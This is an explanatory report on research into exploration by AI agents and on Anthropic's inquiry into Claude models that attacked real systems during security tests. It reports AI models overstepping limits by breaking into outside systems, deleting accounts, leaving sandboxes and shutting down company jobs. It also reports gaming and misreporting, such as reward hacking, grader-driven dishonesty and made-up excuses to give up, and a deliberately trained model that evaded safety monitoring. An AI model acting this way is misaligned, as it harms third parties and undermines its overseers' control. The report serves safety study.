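### Training on tasks alone reduces looking around

An agent that knows its training environments well can often finish a task without investigating anything. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects exploration. They gave agents no task and up to 100 steps to explore each of three text-based worlds, which simulated household chores, science experiments and crafting. For each world, they had listed checkpoints, such as places, important objects and things an agent could do with them, and they scored each agent by the percentage it discovered.

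Training with task rewards lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. The trained agents often stopped early. In the science world, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before training and 7 after.

Part of the drop may come from the test, because an agent trained only on tasks may not have learned how to act without one. But agents showed the same weakness when they had a task. In the failed attempts that Ye and colleagues examined, the task-trained agent often repeated an action that had already proved invalid. Its information-seeking rate was 1.0 per cent, and its error-recovery rate was zero.

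To correct this, the researchers added one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarded each exploration run according to the share of checkpoints the agent discovered. The rate of repeated actions in failed attempts fell from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent, and agents recovered from 20.1 per cent of errors. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when it could explore before starting. The agent trained only on tasks did not improve when given the same chance to explore.

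Larger models do not necessarily have this problem. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, found 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints, compared with 49.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. When the researchers gave Claude's notes to a separate Qwen3-4B agent, the agent's success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from the untrained small models slightly lowered it. It is unclear from this comparison whether Claude's thoroughness comes from its size, its training or both.

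### Fewer approaches in unfamiliar environments

Training can also reduce the variety of an agent's attempts. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose one agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt, and another always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the first agent solves 20 per cent on average and the second solves 50 per cent. With eight attempts, the second still solves 50 per cent, while the first solves about 83 per cent.

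Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that reinforcement learning can push an agent from the first pattern towards the second. They trained four small models on games whose boards were strings of symbols, which the models could not easily read. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after training.

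| Model | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 8 attempts | Frozen Lake, 1 attempt | Frozen Lake, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

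The paper calls this pattern exploration collapse. In Frozen Lake it appears in all four models, although the drop for the smallest one is slight. The Sokoban results are much weaker, since only one model clearly got worse over eight attempts and two got better. In two environments presented in ordinary English, a household simulation and a simulated online shop, success rose on both measures.

The researchers think the agents narrowed their approach because they didn't understand the game. To fix this, they had each model play, then trained it to describe the current board and predict the next one before training it on reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 59.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles in one attempt and 69.5 per cent within eight, both higher than before any training.

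Pass@k measures variety between separate attempts, not whether an agent seeks information within a single attempt. An agent that always began by testing what each button did would show little variety between attempts but would still be exploring sensibly.

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how much it has learned about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in a text game and then quizzed them about it. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8 per cent of the tasks and Qwen3-32B only 34.4 per cent, but Qwen3-32B answered more of the questions correctly (58.6 per cent, against 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.1). Both did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can discover only by interacting with the object.

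### Seeing information without using it

Exploration helps an agent only if it uses what it finds. To test whether agents do this, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents could find them. In two sets of programming and terminal tasks, they added a file to the agent's working folder with a name that identified it as the solution. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday chores such as email through simulated apps, they added a command that was documented as returning the full solution.

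Agents saw the solution in about 80 per cent of the terminal runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, the open model gpt-oss-120b read about the command in 97.5 per cent of runs and used it in 0.5 per cent. A second model reviewed the reasoning in runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, and found no case in which the agent rejected it as suspicious. The agent's reasoning usually didn't mention the solution.

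The researchers then compared narrow and broad training data by fine-tuning copies of one model to imitate successful runs from either AppWorld or a wider range of terminal tasks. This fine-tuning did not use reinforcement learning. The table shows results in AppWorld with the solution available.

| Training data | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 10 attempts | Used the solution in a given attempt |
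|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld only (narrow) | 44.2% | 65.8% | 3.7% |
| Terminal tasks (broad) | 34.5% | 69.0% | 6.3% |

The narrowly trained agent did better with a single attempt, but the broadly trained agent did better when both had ten. The broadly trained agent was also more likely to use what it found. The same crossover appeared in AppWorld without the planted solutions, so it isn't an artefact of the test. But broad data was not always better. On software repair tasks, a copy trained on similar tasks used the planted solution in 21.5 per cent of runs, compared with 14.8 per cent for the copy trained on terminal tasks.

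At test time, more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution in terminal tasks from 11 to 37 per cent. A dedicated editing tool improved agents' success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways to train the missing curiosity through imitation, including removing files during a run and restoring them later, but none worked.

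This measure of curiosity is ambiguous for safety because an agent that scored higher could be more observant, less scrupulous or both. A developer who wants an agent to notice useful code would be pleased to see it open the file, but one worried about reward hacking might call the same action cheating.

### How unbalanced tasks create a habit

In the earlier example of the unknown option, the agent relied on its prior because it couldn't tell which kind of task it was in. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that unbalanced training can produce a fixed preference even when the agent can tell.

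One example has two contexts and two actions. In the first context, action 1 gives a reward of 0.6 and action 2 gives 0.4. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent sees the rewards, z₁ and z₂, before it chooses. A fraction ρ of training episodes have the first context. Whatever ρ is, the best policy is to take action 1 in the first context and action 2 in the second.

The agent's preference for action 1, expressed as log-odds, is

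w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ let the preference depend on the context. The biases b₁ and b₂ shift it by the same amount in both contexts. All four numbers start at zero, so the agent begins by choosing at random. Training uses REINFORCE, the basic method from Brennan and colleagues' experiments. On average, it proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, b₁ rises at a rate of 0.05 × (2ρ − 1), and b₂ falls at the same rate.
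2. If ρ = 0.5, that rate is zero. The biases stay at zero while the weights grow, and the agent learns to follow the context.
3. If ρ = 0.8, the biases start to favour action 1 in both contexts. The weights change too, but the two contexts look so similar that the biases have much more effect at first. In the second context, the agent becomes more likely to choose the wrong action.
4. Once the agent is almost always right in the first context, those episodes hardly change it any more. The second context then has more influence, and the weights slowly overcome the biases.

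The last stage can take a very long time. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8, the preference for action 1 still overrode the second context over 800,000 updates. Developers often use weight decay to keep a network's parameters small, but this can make the preference permanent, so that the last stage never arrives. With weight decay, agents trained at ρ = 0.7 or above ended up strongly favouring action 1 in both contexts. Under the mild imbalance of ρ = 0.6, they did almost as well as agents with balanced training.

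The problem is hard to detect from the average reward. At ρ = 0.8, an agent that always takes action 1 earns 0.56 per episode, compared with 0.60 for the best policy. If it then moves to a setting with only the second context, it earns 0.40.

Suppose action 1 is to carry on with a task and action 2 is to stop and ask. A training set in which carrying on is right 80 per cent of the time could produce an agent that carries on even when its input shows that it should stop. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is in a language model, which can distinguish contexts far better than an agent with four parameters. In a large model, the problem is most plausible when situations that call for stopping look nearly the same as those that call for carrying on.

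### Rewarding early attempts for later success

In the methods discussed so far, each attempt earns credit only for its own result. Jiang and colleagues changed this with LaMer, which links up to three attempts at a task, with a written reflection after each failure. LaMer meets the conditions for exploration that Rentschler and Roberts had tested in small agents.

The agent keeps its reflections and a record of its earlier attempts, and it stops after its first success. Credit for each action includes the later rewards in the same attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward of the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward of the one after that. Credit for each reflection comes from the attempt that follows it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update then adjusts the model's weights.

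The factor of 0.6, called the cross-episode discount, sets how willing the agent should be to sacrifice its first attempt. Suppose the agent can either play directly, with a 40 per cent chance of success each time and nothing to learn from failure, or spend the first attempt exploring, which always fails, and then succeed 90 per cent of the time. With a discount of 0.6, playing directly is worth slightly more than exploring (0.60 versus 0.57). Raising the discount to 0.9 makes exploring worth more (0.88 versus 0.73). Ordinary training would give the failed first attempt no credit.

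The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper (uncovering squares while avoiding hidden mines) and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best ordinary method they tested, using the same number of attempts per update. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task and method | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 attempts | Within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
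| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer agents improved greatly with a second and third attempt, while agents with ordinary training barely improved. After three attempts, the LaMer agents were well ahead in every task. On the first attempt, however, they were worse in Minesweeper and Webshop, by 7.9 and 5.6 percentage points, so a user who needs those tasks done correctly the first time would do better with the ordinary agent.

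Much of the improvement came from the agents' reflections. In Sokoban, agents that kept only their reflections solved 56.4 per cent of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8 per cent for agents that kept only the record of earlier attempts. Minesweeper agents did best with a discount of 0.9, while agents on the other tasks did best with 0.6, which suggests that early exploration matters more when most of the information on the board is hidden. On two kinds of household chore absent from training, LaMer agents succeeded in 81.0 and 50.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for agents given ordinary training.

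Chen, Shi and colleagues extended the idea from repeated attempts at one task to a series of different tasks in the same environment. In one game, four buttons moved the player in four directions, and the direction assigned to each button changed with each new environment. After each task, the agent updated a note to itself, and it earned credit for its success in later tasks. Training raised the success rate on the first task from about 18 to 45 per cent, and on the fourth from 28 to 76 per cent. The first task remained hard because the agent still had to find out what the buttons did.

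### Cheap failures and unmeasured harm

A failed attempt in LaMer's training does little more than delay the agent. If it hits a mine, it can start the same board again, and a wrong purchase in Webshop spends no real money. This resembles the instant reset in the earlier worked example, which removed the chance of ruin from the agent's calculation. If the first failure were final, only the first column of results would matter, and LaMer's advantage would disappear in two of the three tasks.

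The main results of these exploration studies count solved tasks, discovered checkpoints, correct quiz answers and uses of planted solutions, but include no measure of harm. In Ye and colleagues' study, an agent that opened every cupboard would get the same score whether or not it broke dishes in the process.

Training agents to explore could make them more or less safe. An agent that investigates before acting may notice that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's records, whereas the task-trained agents in *Look Before You Leap* often repeated invalid actions without checking anything. But an agent that has learned to treat its first failure as information may treat a real system as something to test by breaking it. LaMer's lower success on first attempts is consistent with this concern but doesn't establish it, since an attempt at Minesweeper might also fail because the agent runs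 out of moves. Counting the mines each agent hits on its first attempt would help settle the question for Minesweeper.

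## Training conditions behind reckless behaviour in frontier models

After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its training records for causes and published its assessment in September 2026. It found no single root cause, but it identified several conditions that may have contributed, including a decision about one model's training that it now calls a mistake.

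### Four incidents during security tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a secret piece of text on a target computer. The same outside partner built all of them. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but an error had left the exercises connected. Anthropic put the error down to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions also failed to state which systems were off limits. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

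- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
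- Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user's account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times during the run, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it broke into an outside system.

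Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In two of the incidents the assigned target had disappeared, and in a third the model's attempts on it had failed for most of the session. Mythos 5's case is less clear, because Anthropic thinks publishing harmful software may have been the exercise's intended solution. Publishing it would have been harmless if the internet had been simulated, as the instructions implied.

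But the misleading instructions can't explain every incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test. Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### How the models handled signs that the systems were real

Besides recklessness, Anthropic identified a fault it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions, and it usually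 described the results as part of a simulation.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model said yes in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, at around action 1,400. The evidence had been accumulating throughout, so a model that weighed it properly should have said yes more often.

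Changing how the model described its situation did not reliably change its actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers edited the record to add signs of a real system. The share of replays in which the model's output described the target as possibly real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, as it had before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 per cent of them.

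Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. Proof that the company had existed for years made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A forceful instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. A test of whether a model can recognise a real system would therefore have missed this fault.

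These replays have weaknesses. Each one starts from a record that already contains the model's earlier actions, which may push the model to continue, and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

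### A simulated version of the exercise

To compare models, Anthropic built new capture-the-flag exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted harmful software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system at least once. Out of 150 runs, 82 per cent were severely harmful for Mythos 5, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the two newest models in the comparison.

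A second test used ordinary software and data tasks that the model could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The table gives the share of runs with severe harm in the first test and the share with an attempt to cross the limits in the second.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
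| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value. The AI model that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions. The models that did harm also correctly described some part of the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it treated the computers as real but the people or companies as bots or actors.

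These caveats don't explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the others, since all the models faced the same kind of exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they did reach that conclusion.

The newest models are not clearly safer than the older ones. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6. This may be partly because a more capable model can complete harmful actions that a weaker one would fail to complete. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures.

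The same model can look careful or reckless depending on where a test begins, and a single recklessness score would hide this difference. When the researchers started Opus 5 at the beginning of Mythos 5's plan, it declined to proceed every time. It almost never declined when they started it at the point where the internal research model had turned on neighbouring systems.

### Recklessness in everyday work

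Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes similar behaviour outside security tests. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it shut down every similar job running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions.

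In a test for reckless behaviour that simulated production work under time pressure, the final version took destructive actions in only 0.3 per cent of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5 per cent. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

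The incidents were unexpected. They occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which were difficult to imitate in Anthropic's automated tests. A 24-hour review before the first internal release also missed the problem.

OpenAI reported a related tendency in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, which include Sol and Terra. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had asked for, though absolute rates remained low. The finding suggests that the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's training, but it doesn't show what causes it.

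### Tasks with no permitted solution

Anthropic thinks that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It is particularly concerned about environments where a model can cheat and those it can solve only by cheating.

A small bug can make a task impossible. One of Mythos Preview's training tasks required it to delete some files, but the environment didn't provide the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, which produced a valid solution. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach a model to ignore implied restrictions more generally.

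When only a finished result earns a reward, a task that is impossible within the rules can teach an agent to break them but can't teach it to stop. Suppose GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, samples 16 attempts at such a task, and a finished result earns a reward of 1. If all 16 fail, training changes nothing. If one succeeds by guessing somebody's password, the average reward is 1/16, so that attempt is 15/16 above average and the other 15 are each 1/16 below it. Training then makes password guessing more likely and what the agent did in the other attempts less likely, including any in which it stopped and reported the problem.

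Anthropic found that during training, Mythos 5 took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions in about 0.025 per cent of episodes, or one in 4,000, and called them acceptable because the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, some of which could no longer be solved as intended. The model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts. Anthropic does not report how often such actions earned reward.

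By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent for problems that included exploitable grading, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

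### Training in places that are never real

Most training environments are simulations, because developers don't want a partly trained model to act on real bank accounts. Anthropic suspects that this inclines models to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training episode, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket and reasoned that this was fine because it was in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but its assumption that anything is allowed in a simulation is worrying because a model can't always tell whether it is in one.

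This resembles the learned prior in the earlier bandit examples. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 internet-like settings in training were simulated, and that some sign is 20 times as common on the real internet as in the simulations. A model that had learned those odds would give the setting a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, rising to about 2 per cent once the sign appeared, so it would be reasonable to doubt a single sign.

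But the estimate should rise to about 29 per cent after two independent signs of the same strength, and to about 89 per cent after three. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and became less willing to acknowledge the danger for most of that time. A strong prior explains its first mistake much better than its failure to correct it. The model could have reasoned that one very elaborate simulation would produce all the signs at once, and it mentioned elaborate simulations in its written reasoning. But it never systematically tested this idea after it reached the real internet.

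The training records also fit this explanation imperfectly. In certain families of computer and website tasks, Anthropic measured how often models excused risky or dishonest acts by calling the setting simulated. Mythos 5's rate fell from 0.65 per cent early in training to 0.14 per cent late in training. Opus 5's late rate was slightly higher, at 0.21 per cent, yet it did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated security exercise. Mythos 5's early rate stands out, but a habit that faded during training does not easily explain what the finished model did.

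### Grading that a model can exploit

Reward hacking can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. The model had apparently learned this in other environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

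The company then tested the effect deliberately by training a large model on 80 real environments that had been reward-hacked in an earlier training run or had failed a quality review because a model could cheat in them. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to succeed. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

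One simulation was based on an incident involving OpenAI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made attacking the simulated company technically easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The deliberately trained model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

The damage was selective, and the model seemed to behave well in tests where there was no apparent grader and misbehaviour offered no route to a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. It would therefore have done well on many standard tests of behaviour.

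This is the best evidence that a training condition can cause reckless behaviour, because the researchers changed the training and compared the model before and after. But they used only environments known to be exploitable, while in a normal training run most environments are sound. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to flawed environments is enough to produce the behaviour, but it did not test how much a few would matter.

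The deliberately trained model also only partly reproduces Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although it was the worst of the ordinary models in the other security exercise. Mythos 5 also kept describing real systems as simulated, whereas the deliberately trained model sometimes attacked outside systems after describing them as real. The two models may have become reckless in different ways.

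### When the grader's wishes decide

A model that cheats may have learned one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or it may have become reward-seeking more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured general reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of training.

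The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second, so if they use it in 80 and 20 per cent of their programs, the gap is 60 points. A model that ignores the grader and always writes the same way has a gap of zero.

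The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the invented documents set two parties against each other with no grader involved, so reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. To check their measure, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The gap in one model was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. It changed far less in the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

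In another part of the study, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. An early version of o3 was about equally honest whichever result it had learned graders reward, but a late version's honesty depended heavily on which result that was.

Rewarding a model for stopping at obstacles might teach it to respect them, or it might teach it only that graders currently like to see it stop. Either way, the model would score equally well in training. But a model that had learned only what graders like could push past an obstacle once it concluded that nobody was grading it, or that the grader wanted results.

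### The stopping tasks that Mythos 5 did without

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few stopping tasks. To create a stopping task, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an existing task impossible, then reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The developers weren't sure the tasks were any good, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy.

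Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with the tasks and one without them. The second was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so the company released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

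Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with a wider set of alignment environments. It then scored each model for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
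| New branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

Biased reasoning fell in both branches. Ordinary training lowered the mean by 1.1 points, and training with more alignment environments lowered it by 2.4. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing unrelated models.

The published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks that Anthropic removed, because the new branch had a broader set of alignment environments, which Anthropic had expanded since it trained Mythos 5. It also doesn't separate the effect of the stopping tasks from the effects of the others or of the penalty on questions.

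The penalty could plausibly have mattered. Suppose an agent gains 1 point of reward for a necessary question and loses 0.1 for an unnecessary one. It should then ask only when it thinks the question has at least a 9 per cent chance of being necessary. If the thing at risk belongs to a stranger and doesn't affect the reward, the agent gains nothing by asking and may be penalised, so it gets the most reward by never asking. Opus 4.7, for instance, almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack the real company, though nothing suggests that its training included the same penalty.

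### Evidence against a simple explanation

If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic looked for mild forms, in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. The share of such episodes fell from 3.4 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0 per cent late in the run. It also fell in Mythos Preview, and stayed roughly flat, at between 2 and 3 per cent, in the three other models.

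This counts against the idea that the environments steadily reinforced the habit. But it doesn't rule out that training contributed, because none of these episodes was nearly as severe as the Mythos 5 incident, and rates of the mild form did not consistently predict a model's behaviour in later tests. A behaviour can also persist because training does too little to remove it.

Among the mild episodes, the most common type, at 42.1 per cent, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. In 18.6 per cent, the model made up an excuse to give up, and in only 0.5 per cent did it argue that the situation wasn't real. Biased reasoning can therefore lead a model to stop as well as to carry on, and a poorly designed stopping task might reward made-up excuses.

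Models with worse biased-reasoning scores don't consistently do more harm. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst scores of the models that Anthropic tested, yet it did severe harm in only 21 per cent of runs in the simulated security exercise. Mythos 5 had a somewhat better score and did severe harm in 82 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios differed and Mythos 5 is more capable, but they make it risky to assume that the new branch, with its mean of 2.8, would have done much less damage. Anthropic has not reported how often that branch does severe harm.

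Some evidence suggests that training strengthens related habits. For its system card on Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected transcripts in which the model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the bad action. It then had both the final model and the original pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, continue from there. Cheating at tasks and overeager actions had increased most with later training, while destructive actions and concealment had become slightly less common. For some behaviours, Anthropic found training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

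This comparison is weak because a pretrained model has no settled way of acting as an agent, and because each transcript may already have contained clues to what came next. Still, it suggests that training can make an agent more eager to finish a task without making it more inclined to destroy things for their own sake.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes several ways training data can lead to bad behaviour. A model may repeat an act that earned reward, a minor bad habit may grow into a different and worse one, or the training examples may each look harmless but be unbalanced as a collection. Leaving out the stopping tasks seems to fit the third route, since a model can learn that carrying on is nearly always right without any single task rewarding something wrong. The proof in *Connect the Dots* showed how that could happen in a very small agent.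 In April Anthropic expected such imbalances to cause less severe problems, partly because it saw no reason for the resulting behaviour to be consistent across situations. But they are harder to find, because no single environment looks wrong to a reviewer who checks them one at a time.

### Persistence or novelty-seeking?

Most of the evidence suggests that persistence at a task drove these models more than any attraction to unfamiliar things. Opus 4.7 worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions before it tried anything outside the exercise. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes repeated a failed action hundreds of times, which is close to the opposite of novelty-seeking. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal other than the exercise.

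An experiment with the internal research model supports this view. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. When they replayed the exercise from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. An agent drawn to unfamiliar systems for their own sake would have had a reason to keep exploring. The option worked less well when the replay started later, at the point where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real. It then gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays.

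The models' own recent actions also strongly influenced what they did next. When a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing Mythos 5 read before acting, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55 per cent, and with three turns in 40 per cent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. External testers of Mythos Preview found something similar when they gave models a record that showed the models already starting to undermine a piece of safety research. The later of the two Mythos Preview versions continued in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

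The blocked exercises resemble the position of the forager that can't survive the night on a steady supply of food, and an exit without penalty removes the pressure to gamble. But the comparison is limited, because the evidence suggests that destructive actions came from haste more than from anything like desperation. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity corresponding to emotions in an early version of Mythos Preview and artificially strengthened them. Strengthening patterns linked to calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening those linked to frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

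Exploration still had a part in the incidents, because a persistent agent needs new methods when its first ones fail. In one episode, Mythos Preview was searching for login details that it had not been given. An internal pattern linked to persisting after failure became active after each error, and patterns linked to fallback methods and changes of approach were also active as the model escalated. The model seems to have tried unfamiliar routes as a means of finishing the task.

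The incidents cannot fully separate novelty-seeking from a drive to finish the task, because the forbidden route was usually also the unfamiliar one. A better experiment would give an agent a blocked task and two ways forward, a familiar one that breaks a rule and an unfamiliar one that is harmless but unlikely to work. A novelty-seeking agent would try the harmless route, while an agent driven only to finish would break the rule.

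## Ways to train caution, and what they cost

The stopping tasks that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training deal with only one kind of situation. Researchers have also tried to train broader caution by limiting how much harm agents may cause, making them pessimistic about whatever they don't know, fixing some of their reactions in advance, training them to act like a risk-averse character, and letting them ask for help. Each method has drawbacks, and most work only if somebody has identified the danger beforehand.

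### A budget for harm

An ordinary reward combines success and harm in one number, so enough success can make up for any harm. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. After each action, the environment returns a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle, and the designer sets a budget δ for the total cost of an episode. For an agent that adapts to a new task over K episodes, Moeini and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

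E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K], subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every episode k

where G_k is the total reward in episode k and C_k is the total cost. The limit applies to the first episode too, when the agent knows least about the task.

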